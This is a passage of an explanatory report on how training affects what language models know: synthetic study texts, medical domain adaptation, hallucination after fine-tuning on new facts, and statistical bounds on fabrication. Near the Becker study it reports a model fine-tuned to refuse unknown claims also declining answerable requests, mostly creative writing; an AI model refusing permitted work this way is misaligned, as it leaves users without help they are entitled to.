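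This is a very good result for a model with 8 billion weights, but the same model had reached 66% on SimpleWikiQA after training on only the articles behind the test. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because SimpleQA also contains questions without a Wikipedia source, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the model learns much less from each article when it trains on all of Wikipedia. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, 8 billion weights can hold all of English Wikipedia, though Llama's weights already held a great deal of other material. WikiExpert may also have stored many facts that it cannot recall, but Lin and colleagues did not test for that.

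WikiExpert also became worse at some other tasks, even though half of its training text was general. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 54% to 49%, and its score on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, fell from 48% to 39%. It lost about three points on simple science questions. On the other seven general tests, it stayed within a point and a half of the original model. The general text may have contained too little mathematics and code to preserve those skills.

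### Seven fixed prompts

A developer may not need a separate study plan for every document. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same seven prompts to every document many times over. In response, a model writes the key concepts, a mind map, the implications, difficult questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and an explanation in the style of a teacher. The prompts also include an instruction to keep strictly to the source, which should reduce invented details in the training text.

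The main test used 200 short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and 974 questions about them. Qwen2.5-7B answered 31.3% of the questions correctly before training and 91.3% after training, both without seeing the passages. The untrained model answered 91.4% correctly with the passages in its prompt. For these short passages, training worked about as well as supplying the text.

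Reaching that accuracy took 120 million tokens of synthetic text, about 4,000 times the length of the passages. A typical passage has roughly 150 tokens, so the model trained on about 600,000 tokens for each one. With 22 million tokens, the seven prompts gave a somewhat lower accuracy of 87.7%.

Once there was plenty of text, the choice of method made little difference on this test, with one exception. Plain paraphrases reached 86.9%, synthetic questions 89.6% and Active Reading 90.3%. The exception was SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the study texts. It did best when there was little text but levelled off at 74.2%. Tang and colleagues found that its texts had become very repetitive, which supports the idea that variety matters.

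Scores were lower on longer documents. The team trained Llama 3 8B on 265 texts of about 5,000 tokens each from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of long-text comprehension. Accuracy rose from 39% to 57% with the seven prompts and to 52% with Active Reading. The synthetic text was only about 350 times as long as the originals, so the lower scores may reflect harder questions, less repetition or both. When the team tested strategies one at a time on five of the documents, many of the strategies Active Reading produced helped very little, and some left the model less accurate than before training.

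Training can also help a model combine facts from different documents. The questions in MultiHop-RAG require facts from several articles. After training on all 609 articles in the collection, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 61% to 87% and Llama 3 8B's from 73% to 88%. Both models scored high before this training, so some questions must have been answerable, or easy to guess, without the articles.

### From documents to whole fields

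A developer building an assistant for doctors has no fixed list of documents that contains every answer. Developers commonly continue pretraining a general model on a lot of medical text, often research articles from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. Teams that released such models usually reported that the models did better on medical questions than general models.

Many of those reports rested on weak comparisons. Some teams compared their model with one of a different size or design. Others used the same prompt for every model, although a small change in wording or layout can alter a model's score considerably. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the exact general models they were built from. The extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language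 and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covers 22 sets of text questions and ten medical models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

For each model and each set of questions, the team tried up to 110 combinations of prompt layout and worked examples, and kept the one that did best on separate practice questions. To allow for chance, they randomly resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a medical model as better or worse only if the middle 95% of these differences were all above or all below zero.

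The table shows how often a medical model did better or worse than its original when the prompt included three worked examples. Each figure is a percentage of all pairings of a medical model with a set of questions.

| Questions and form of answer | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, free text | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge, listed options only | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |
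| Clinical notes, free text | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

The first two rows use the same questions but different ways of answering. In the first, the model writes a free reply, which counts as correct only if it matches the right option. In the second, the model can choose only from the answer letters. This restriction removed most of the medical models' losses and hardly affected their wins. Many of the losses therefore came from replies in the wrong form, and the medical training harmed the models' knowledge less than it appears to in the first row. It didn't add much knowledge either, since the medical models were clearly better in only about one case in nine.

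Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have learned from the same or very similar medical articles. In that case, further training on those articles adds little new information.

The clinical notes doctors write about patients pose a different problem because they contain abbreviations, jargon and grammatical errors, and look very different from journal articles. Four of the ten medical models were trained mainly on articles, two of them on clinical guidelines as well. In the free-text tests on notes, none of the four beat the model it was built from more often than it lost to it. Two models did much better than the rest when given no worked examples, gaining about 20 points on tasks such as determining from a full-length note whether a patient has asthma. Their training data included material written as conversations. They were built from Llama 2 70B, which had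 not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the gain may come from learning how to respond to a question at all.

The team also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 points higher on medical knowledge, but not significantly higher on clinical notes.

### Newer medical models

All ten of those models date from 2023 or 2024, and more recent medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical tasks, including six built for medicine. It ranked them by a weighted average win rate, which reflects how each model compares with the others across many tests, so a rise of 0.04 doesn't mean four more correct answers in every hundred.

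The clearest comparison is between Gemma 3, Google's family of open general models, and MedGemma, its medical version. On tests with checkable answers, the win rate rose from 0.321 for Gemma 3 to 0.378 for MedGemma in the models with 4 billion weights, and from 0.461 to 0.502 in those with 27 billion. MedGemma also did better on most of the individual tests.

Results for other pairs were less clear. Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model with 235 billion weights, scored slightly lower than the original general model on the checkable tests (0.598 against 0.603) but higher on open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516). *Medmarks* gives inconsistent figures for AntAngelMed, another medical model. The text reports an improvement over its original model from 0.517 to 0.552, but a table lists the two models at 0.489 and 0.487.

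Unlike Jeong and colleagues, Warner and colleagues did not choose a separate prompt for each model. They noticed that medical models were more likely to ignore instructions about answer format, and they wrote their grading software to accept correct answers in unexpected formats. This makes it less likely that formatting distorted the comparison. But some of the tests have public practice questions, and a medical model trained on them would have an advantage. Warner also works at Sophont, a medical AI company, which may have an interest in the case for specialised models.

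The best general models still outperformed all the medical ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a win rate of 0.663 on the checkable tests and GPT-5.1 had 0.640. These models are probably much larger than MedGemma, so their lead does not show that medical training is useless, but it would matter to a hospital choosing a product.

Medical training seems to help small models most. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compares the same two families on difficult cases from eight medical specialties. With 4 billion weights, MedGemma beat Gemma 3 in most specialties, and its diagnostic accuracy score in nephrology was 0.241 higher. With 27 billion weights, it did better in some specialties but had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. Perhaps the larger Gemma 3 had already learned much of what the medical training taught.

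The language of the documents also matters. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued training three general models on German medical text from the web. The models with about 7 billion weights improved greatly on German medical tests. After the extra training, one of them won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a general model with 24 billion weights as it had before. German medical text is much scarcer than English, so these models probably had more to learn from it.

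### Medical training or the right documents?

A developer with a collection of medical papers can train a model on them or place the relevant ones in its prompt. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared the benefits of these two approaches using 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Each model wrote the conclusion of a meta-analysis, in one condition from the title alone and in another with the abstracts of all the pooled studies. Three other models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

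Answering from memory, MedGemma 27B scored 2.17 and the general model, Gemma 27B, scored 1.77. With the abstracts, they scored 2.72 and 2.58. Medical training added 0.40 points without the abstracts and 0.14 with them. Giving Gemma the abstracts added 0.81 points, so a developer who could do only one of the two would have done better to supply the abstracts.

The first of these gaps between the models was statistically significant (p = 0.004) and the second narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054), so a small benefit from medical training may remain even when the model has the documents. Nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science also rated a sample of 20 meta-analyses. Their ratings showed gaps of similar size, but neither was significant with so few cases.

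Other tests also suggest that medical training helps more with remembering facts than with using them. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2%, and was among the best on multiple-choice knowledge questions. It trailed the best general models on open-ended work, scoring 82% for writing treatment plans and 88% for answering a series of linked questions, where they scored around 96%.

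Specialised models do worse than general ones on some tests. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training, ranks commercial general models first, open general models second and medical models last. Because these models differ in size and age, the ranking is little evidence of the effect of medical training. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, between the medical model UltraMedical and a general model from the same Llama family. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The models' internals suggested that medical training had made UltraMedical rely too heavily on the parts that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising its knowledge.

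These findings concern particular models, and better training data might have produced better ones. But they show that a developer cannot assume that training a model on a field's text will make it more accurate in that field. The developer has to compare the trained model with the original on the kind of text and questions that users will bring.

### What the accuracy scores cover

The experiments with chosen documents measured accuracy on questions that the documents answer. Lin and colleagues made SimpleWikiQA by keeping the questions that had a Wikipedia article as a source, and then trained the model on those articles. The 974 questions in Tang and colleagues' main test all concern the 200 passages. These results suggest that a model trained on a shop's returns handbook can become very good at answering questions about the rules in it. But a customer may also ask about a product that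 the handbook never mentions, and neither team measured how often their models invented answers to questions that the documents didn't cover.

The published scores are not enough to settle this, because accuracy counts a wrong answer and a refusal the same way. The model trained with Active Reading did not correctly answer 34% of the SimpleWikiQA questions. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, could therefore be anywhere from +32, if it answered all of those questions wrongly, to +66, if it declined them all. WikiExpert was tested on a wider range of questions, but Lin and colleagues again reported only the share it got right.

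The medical comparisons also do not separately measure how often models make things up. Jeong's team used only questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so a model that did not know the answer could still guess. *Medmarks* includes one test of how well models judge their own knowledge and another designed to provoke hallucination, but its main comparison of medical and general models combines these with all the other tests in a single win rate. The most direct evidence in these studies is UltraMedical's overconfidence about jargon, which suggests that training on a subject can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

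Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on new facts made models hallucinate more, but they did not check whether Active Reading has the same effect.

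## Can teaching a model new facts make it invent others?

Fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can make it give false answers to questions it used to get right. Several teams have shown this in controlled experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The damage is worst after long training on questions and answers alone, and developers can prevent much of it.

Before researchers had measured the problem, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions whether or not it has learned the answers. Suppose a developer trains a model to reply "14 March 1952" when asked for an obscure engineer's birthday. The date is correct, but if it was not in the model's earlier training data, the developer is in effect training the model to guess. The model may then invent plausible dates when asked for other people's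 birthdays.

### The first controlled test

To test this idea, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had to find out which facts were new to the model. They used one model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, and short factual questions, such as which country a place is in. They asked each question repeatedly, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four categories:

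- HighlyKnown: the model's most likely answer is right with every prompt.
- MaybeKnown: its most likely answer is right with some prompts only.
- WeaklyKnown: its most likely answer is never right, but the right one sometimes appears when the software picks among less likely tokens at random.
- Unknown: the right answer never appears.

The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, therefore produces a model that has learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones.

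When the training set contained only Unknown facts, longer training lowered accuracy on the test questions from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On HighlyKnown test facts, which the model used to answer reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised their results in a simple formula:

accuracy = constant + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Here K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for Unknown examples. Suppose half the set is known and half Unknown. If the model has learned nine-tenths of the known half and a fifth of the Unknown half, K is 0.45 and U is 0.10, which puts accuracy about 2.5 points above the constant. Once it has learned everything, K and U are both 0.5, and accuracy is half a point below the constant. Early stopping works because Unknown examples do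 little harm until the model learns them, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

The team also tried replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". After this change, longer training stopped lowering accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

These figures count correct answers the model lost, so they cannot show whether it forgot the old facts or learned a habit of guessing. Gekhman's team did not claim to tell the two apart. A user gets a false answer either way, but the two problems may need different fixes.

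### When a whole kind of fact is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied which facts a model starts to get wrong when it is taught new ones. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, covers 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, subject studied and university. They first made 2,000 of these people known to the model by continuing its pretraining on short biographies, each reworded up to 50 times. The other 1,000 remained new to the model.

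Next, they fine-tuned the model on questions such as "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" The baseline model was trained on questions about 1,000 of the known people. In each of four variants, they replaced one kind of fact, such as all the birth years, with facts about the new people. They tested every version on the remaining 1,000 known people and on real-world questions, where the baseline scored 19.9%. The table gives accuracy in percent for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

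| Kind of fact replaced | That kind, baseline | That kind, after replacement | Real-world questions, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Year of death | 65.0 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Subject | 51.9 | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the replaced kind of fact fell by more than half. The other three kinds lost only about 3% of their baseline accuracy, probably because the training data still included known facts of those kinds. The training data included no such facts for the real-world questions, and accuracy on those fell by about 18%.

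The mix of new and known facts within each kind also mattered. When the team replaced some known facts of one kind with new ones and kept the rest, accuracy declined slowly until new facts dominated. When they dropped the rest, accuracy fell sharply even with a few new facts. Some of that fall may come from having fewer practice questions of that kind, but the result still suggests a risk for a company that wants to fine-tune a model on its own refund rules, since the model knows none of them beforehand.

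The damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. In another experiment, the model learned to reason about the invented people, for example to work out whether a birth year is odd. When the team trained the model on one of these tasks with new people, accuracy on the same task fell by 26%. Accuracy fell by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording.

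Dang and colleagues also tested a simple remedy called KnownPatch. They trained the model on new facts first and finished with known ones, which made up 5, 10 or 20% of the data. At 20%, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real-world questions was slightly higher. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact that were left out of the final stage, so the benefit doesn't come only from rehearsing particular answers.

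### What goes wrong inside the model

Dang's team traced the errors to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the model's processing of another. As the share of new facts rose, the model, just before answering, gave less weight to the person's name, and its accuracy fell. A model that gives little weight to "Darreus Hsiao" and more to "What major did" will tend to name a major that fits the question but not the person.

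To check whether the shift in attention caused the errors, the team added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. This prevented much of the damage on the replaced kind of fact and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to names dropped even further than without the penalty, so that drop cannot fully explain the errors. The penalty may have helped simply by limiting how much the model changed.

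In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared three explanations. The model might learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer, as Schulman argued. It might run out of capacity to store facts, so that new ones replace old ones. Or the new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things, because the model represents similar names in similar ways.

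They first reproduced the original effect. After training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost about 15 points on other facts it had known well. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights scored 11 to 12 points below versions trained on known facts alone. Losses were larger, at 18 to 21 points, on facts the models had known less firmly.

To separate the explanations, the team taught the small model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had names spliced from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets completely. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points from its peak, whereas with codes it never fell by more than 4. With 10,000 places, the losses were 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of name and code, and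 10.3 for full names.

A million codes should take up at least as much room as a million names, so this is strong evidence against the idea that the model ran out of space. It is weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code. The team also tested facts that the model had known, while Schulman was mostly concerned about facts that it had not known.

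Kaplan and colleagues also derived a formula for interference from a simplified model of memory:

chance of forgetting a fact ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

Here m is how far the right answer is ahead of the closest wrong answer before training, η is the learning rate, and d is the number of dimensions in which the model represents names. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old fact. The function g falls as the value in brackets rises, so forgetting is less likely when m is large and more likely when the learning rate is high or there are many similar new facts.

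The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it is unreliable for larger comparisons. The team measured an average similarity to real cities of 0.45 for codes and 0.71 for full names, where 1 means identical. Given those figures, the formula predicts that a million codes would do more damage than 10,000 full names, but they did less. The team presents the formula as qualitative.

Their remedy is self-distillation. They trained the model on the new answers but also penalised it when its token probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the loss on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Penalising changes in the weights was much less effective. Self-distillation also reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 when they trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies.

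### Fine-tuning only on what the model knows

Developers usually fine-tune a model to teach it how to respond, and the facts in the example replies are incidental, so they could remove the facts the model doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers.

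The Evidence Rewrite method starts with the untrained model's reply to a prompt. One program splits the reply into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and another model writes a new reply from the claims that pass. The model then trains on these new replies, so it learns from claims that it made itself and that Wikipedia supports.

Recall Rewrite starts with the human reply and tests whether the model can recall each claim in it. A second model, GPT-5 mini, writes five questions about the claim, and the model answers each one twice before training. The claim passes if at least two questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then removes the claims that fail, or replaces the reply with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims passed this test for Qwen 3 4B.

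The team compared these methods with ordinary fine-tuning and two older methods: FLAME, which trains on the model's own replies without checking them, and UNITcut, which removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. The table shows the results when each version of Qwen 3 4B wrote biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate because they were calculated from the published counts and percentages.

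| Training replies | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused half of the requests. Even in the biographies the model did write, 44% of the claims were unsupported. UNITcut looks better for a developer who can't accept so many refusals, since it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones.

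The gains were smaller on a broader test of 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Recall Rewrite raised the supported share there from 77% to 84%, with 55 refusals. With OLMo 3 7B, it raised the share from 78% to 83% on this test and from 37% to 47% on biographies.

The model also refused 66% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused more of the answerable questions too. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average score on four general tests fell by less than a point.

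The best evidence for Schulman's argument comes from another experiment by Becker and colleagues. They made three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 replies and 302 refusals. In the first set, the replies kept only factual claims the model had already learned. In the second, half of the claims were new to the model, and in the third, all of them were. The model trained on the first set refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and 52% of the claims it made were supported. The model trained on the second set refused 13, and 40% of its claims were supported. The model trained on the third refused 4, and 39% of its claims were supported.

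All three versions of the model had seen the same number of refusals, so the claims in the other replies probably made the difference. When those replies contain only known claims, the training examples follow a consistent pattern of answering when the model knows and refusing when it does not. Confident replies with unknown claims break that pattern. This matches earlier work by Katie Kang's team, cited by Dang and colleagues, on how fine-tuned models imitate their unfamiliar training examples. But Becker's team tested only one model and one dataset, and the replies with unknown claims were also shorter, which may have affected the results. The results also differed little between the training sets with half and all unknown claims, so the effect does not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims.

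Evidence suggests that training a model on new facts can make it both forget old ones and guess at answers. Kaplan's experiments make interference a good explanation for the forgetting, while Becker's suggest that unknown facts in the training replies also make the model less likely to say it doesn't know.

### Why teaching documents can still work

These results are consistent with the success of Active Reading and similar methods. Those methods were mostly tested on questions that the training documents answer, whereas the fine-tuning experiments tested facts outside the training data. A model can improve on the first kind of test while getting worse on the second. In Kaplan's experiment, the model that lost 15 points on old facts had learned 95% of the new ones.

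The studies also differ in how much text they used and how varied it was. Gekhman's and Kaplan's teams taught each fact as a single question and answer, repeated in the same words, while Active Reading gave the model a large body of varied text on each one. Varied text might tie a fact more closely to its own subject and so interfere less with neighbouring facts. This is a conjecture, because none of these teams taught the same facts both ways and compared the damage to facts the model already knew.

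Adding new facts through continued pretraining instead of fine-tuning does not seem to protect what a model already knows. Becker's team recommends continued pretraining or retrieval for adding facts because they consider fine-tuning too short to teach them reliably. Yet Dang's team also found damage when they used new facts in continued pretraining, this time as bare questions and answers. In their original set-up, replacing the birth years lowered accuracy on known birth years from 66% to 56%. With ten times as much data, accuracy fell from 82% to 13%. The damage grew with the number of weight updates.

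According to Kaplan's formula, a lower learning rate should help, but Kaplan's team did not test this separately. Dang's team used a rate one-fifth as high and still saw heavy losses. In the Active Reading experiments, a higher rate hurt the model's general knowledge, and mixing in ordinary text repaired it. That text may have worked like KnownPatch, by giving the model practice with what it already knew while it learned something new. A developer who trains a model on a handbook should therefore mix in familiar material and test the model on facts that aren't in the handbook.

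### Does this happen in the largest models?

These experiments do not show that the effect occurs in the largest commercial models. Gekhman's team used a version of PaLM 2, now an old model, and Google has not published that version's size. The largest model of known size tested was Qwen2.5-32B. Dang's team left models above 70 billion weights for future work because they lacked the computing power.

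The effect was no weaker in the larger models tested. Accuracy on the replaced kind of fact fell by 50% in a model with 1 billion weights, 81% in one with 8 billion and 74% in the one with 32 billion. The team trained the two larger models for less time and at a lower learning rate, so these figures don't show a trend, but they give no reason to expect a somewhat larger model to be immune.

Leading models already hold nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested them on, so fewer public facts would be new to them, but a company's private rules still would be. Commercial models also go through further training after the stage that these experiments examine. Becker and colleagues tested the official versions of OLMo 3 7B after successive stages and found that refusals on the 500 biographies rose from 9 after fine-tuning to 229 after the last stage, while the share of claims that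 were supported rose from 31% to 52%. Later training may undo some of the harm, though a company that fine-tunes the finished model on its own facts could bring that harm back.

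## Could a large enough training set cover whatever users ask?

No training set could cover everything that users ask. Many facts follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if its training data contains them, and new ones keep appearing however much text a developer collects. A model that answers every question will be wrong roughly as often as users ask for a fact it has never seen. A model could instead decline those questions, so gaps in the data do not make fabrication inevitable.

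### Facts with a pattern and facts without one

A model can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written that down, because it can learn how to compare numbers from other examples. It cannot work out a stranger's birthday this way. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala call facts of the first kind systematic and facts of the second kind arbitrary. One of their arbitrary facts is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has read many sentences like this can easily write more, but nearly all the new ones will be false.

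Some facts are partly predictable from others. If a person eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model may learn the habit from a few posts and guess the other lunches correctly. The statistical argument covers only facts that a model cannot infer from others. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, though it may do so for other reasons.

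### Estimating what the data has missed

A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates how often facts missing from a training set will come up, even though nobody can list those facts. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Forty famous people appear 20 times each, which makes 800 statements, and another 200 people appear once each.

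If we remove one statement at random, the chance that it was the only one about the person it describes is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If all the statements are independent draws from the same source, the next statement to arrive is statistically no different from the removed one, so the chance that it is about someone new is also about 20%.

This 20% is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements. It is different from the share of people who appear once, which is 200 out of 240 here, or 83%. With a million statements, the estimate falls within 0.6 percentage points of the true figure at least 99% of the time, according to the error limits that Kalai and colleagues give.

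### From unseen facts to false answers

A base model, which has been through pretraining only, tends to be calibrated because pretraining makes it imitate the frequencies in its training text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she predicts a 30% chance of rain.

Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration. They take all the statements that the model gives more than a certain probability, and compare how often these occur in real text with how often the model produces them. The difference, δ, is usually small after pretraining because training tends to remove it. If the model gave these statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability down or up would reduce the training penalty.

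The argument then runs as follows for the birthday example, if every statement in the training text gives a date:

1. About 20% of new birthday questions concern people the training data did not cover.
2. The data contains no clue to these people's birthdays. The proof treats the dates as if someone chose them at random after training had finished, which changes nothing because the model could not have used them.
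3. A calibrated base model has learned that a date follows such a question, so it gives one. With 365 equally likely dates, it is right once in 365 times.
4. It therefore answers about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all birthday questions wrongly.

The exact theorem subtracts some allowances from the singleton rate s. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.9% of questions wrong. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%. The theorem is therefore informative only for very large training sets.

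No one could prove a much higher minimum that holds in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and picks answers to other questions at random. If it is trained on a billion examples with the same singleton rate, its error rate is almost certainly no higher than 20%.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues derive this bound from a more general result that connects generating text with judging whether it is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart.

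Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. The team then proves that

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. Take a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It gets all the false dates right and the true date wrong, and since true dates make up half the test, its error rate in judging is one half. Here V is 1 and δ is 0, so the formula gives a minimum error rate in generating of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. When this model names a date, it is in fact wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

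The general result implies that anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise also leads to false ones, and more data cannot remove some of these causes. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word based only on the previous two. Such a model would use only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It has no way to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. More text would not help, but a model that reads the whole sentence can easily choose correctly. The letter-counting mistakes described earlier are similar, since a model trained to reason step by step avoided them.

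### What the proof assumes

The birthday bound holds under these conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is independent of the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training examples are independent draws, and users' questions come from the same distribution.
- Every reply in the training data is either correct or "I don't know".
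- The model has no information about the answers beyond these examples.

In Kalai and Vempala's earlier proof, the model wrote documents instead of answering questions, and each document contained at most one arbitrary fact. They also assumed that the world doesn't change, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest.

Real training data violates most of these conditions, sometimes in ways that raise the error rate. Web pages contain false statements, which a model may repeat. A model may also fail to store a fact it has seen only once, since the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed many repetitions to fill their capacity. A real base model could therefore get many facts wrong that appear once in its training data, as well as those that never appear.

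Other differences lower the error rate. Users may ask about famous people more often than the training text mentions them. Facts also overlap, so one sentence can answer several questions. For example, the statement about Alexa Wilkins's lunch also shows that she has eaten at Salumeria. The singleton rate is therefore a rough guide to a real model's error rate, even though the theorem is exact.

The bound also fails to explain some well-known fabrications, such as invented references. Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Few published papers should therefore appear only once in the training data, so the bound does not require a calibrated model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another cause, which fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that larger models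 give far more accurate references.

### How slowly more data helps

More data lowers the singleton rate, but how quickly depends on how steeply the frequency of facts falls from common to rare. A common way to describe this fall is a power law, in which the frequency of the r-th most common fact is proportional to 1/r^α. A larger α means a steeper fall.

After n statements, the data has probably covered the facts expected to appear at least once, which reach down to a rank proportional to n^(1/α). Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer facts gives

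unseen share ∝ n^−(1−1/α)

for any α above 1. Smith and colleagues fitted an α of 1.23 to the research concepts in OpenAlex, which makes the exponent −0.187. Ten times as much data then cuts the unseen share by about a third, and halving it takes about 40 times as much. The table shows how strongly the result depends on α.

| α | Unseen share left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the unseen share |
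|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 81% | about 2,000 times as much |
| 1.23 | 65% | about 40 times as much |
| 1.50 | 46% | 8 times as much |
| 2.00 | 32% | 4 times as much |

If 20% of questions concern unseen facts and α is 1.23, ten times as much data would reduce that share to 13%, and a hundred times as much would reduce it to 8.5%. Reaching 1% would take about nine million times as much data. Even multiplying the text in Olmo 3's first training stage by just 40 would require about 236 trillion tokens.

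Covering every question is difficult partly because new text brings new rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that under a power law, a constant fraction of the distinct items in a collection appear exactly once, even as the collection grows. That fraction is 1/α, or 81% when α is 1.23. The singleton rate, the share of all statements whose fact appears only once, still falls because common facts make up a growing share of the statements.

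These figures are illustrative, not measured from a real training set. They assume independent draws from an endless list of facts. The exponent for birthdays or shop opening hours may also differ considerably from the one for research concepts. Real collections may leave more facts unseen than these figures suggest, since Kandpal and colleagues found that independently gathered collections mostly cover the same facts. If the list of facts is finite, the unseen share eventually falls faster than the formula predicts.

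A developer who knows which facts are missing can do much better by choosing documents than by collecting them at random. A complete register of births would supply all the birthdays at once, and training on many rewordings of it could help the model remember them. But the bound applies to each type of fact separately, so the register would not help with questions about what people ate for lunch. This helps explain how training on chosen documents can work very well and still leave the model far from covering whatever users ask.

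### What no training set can contain

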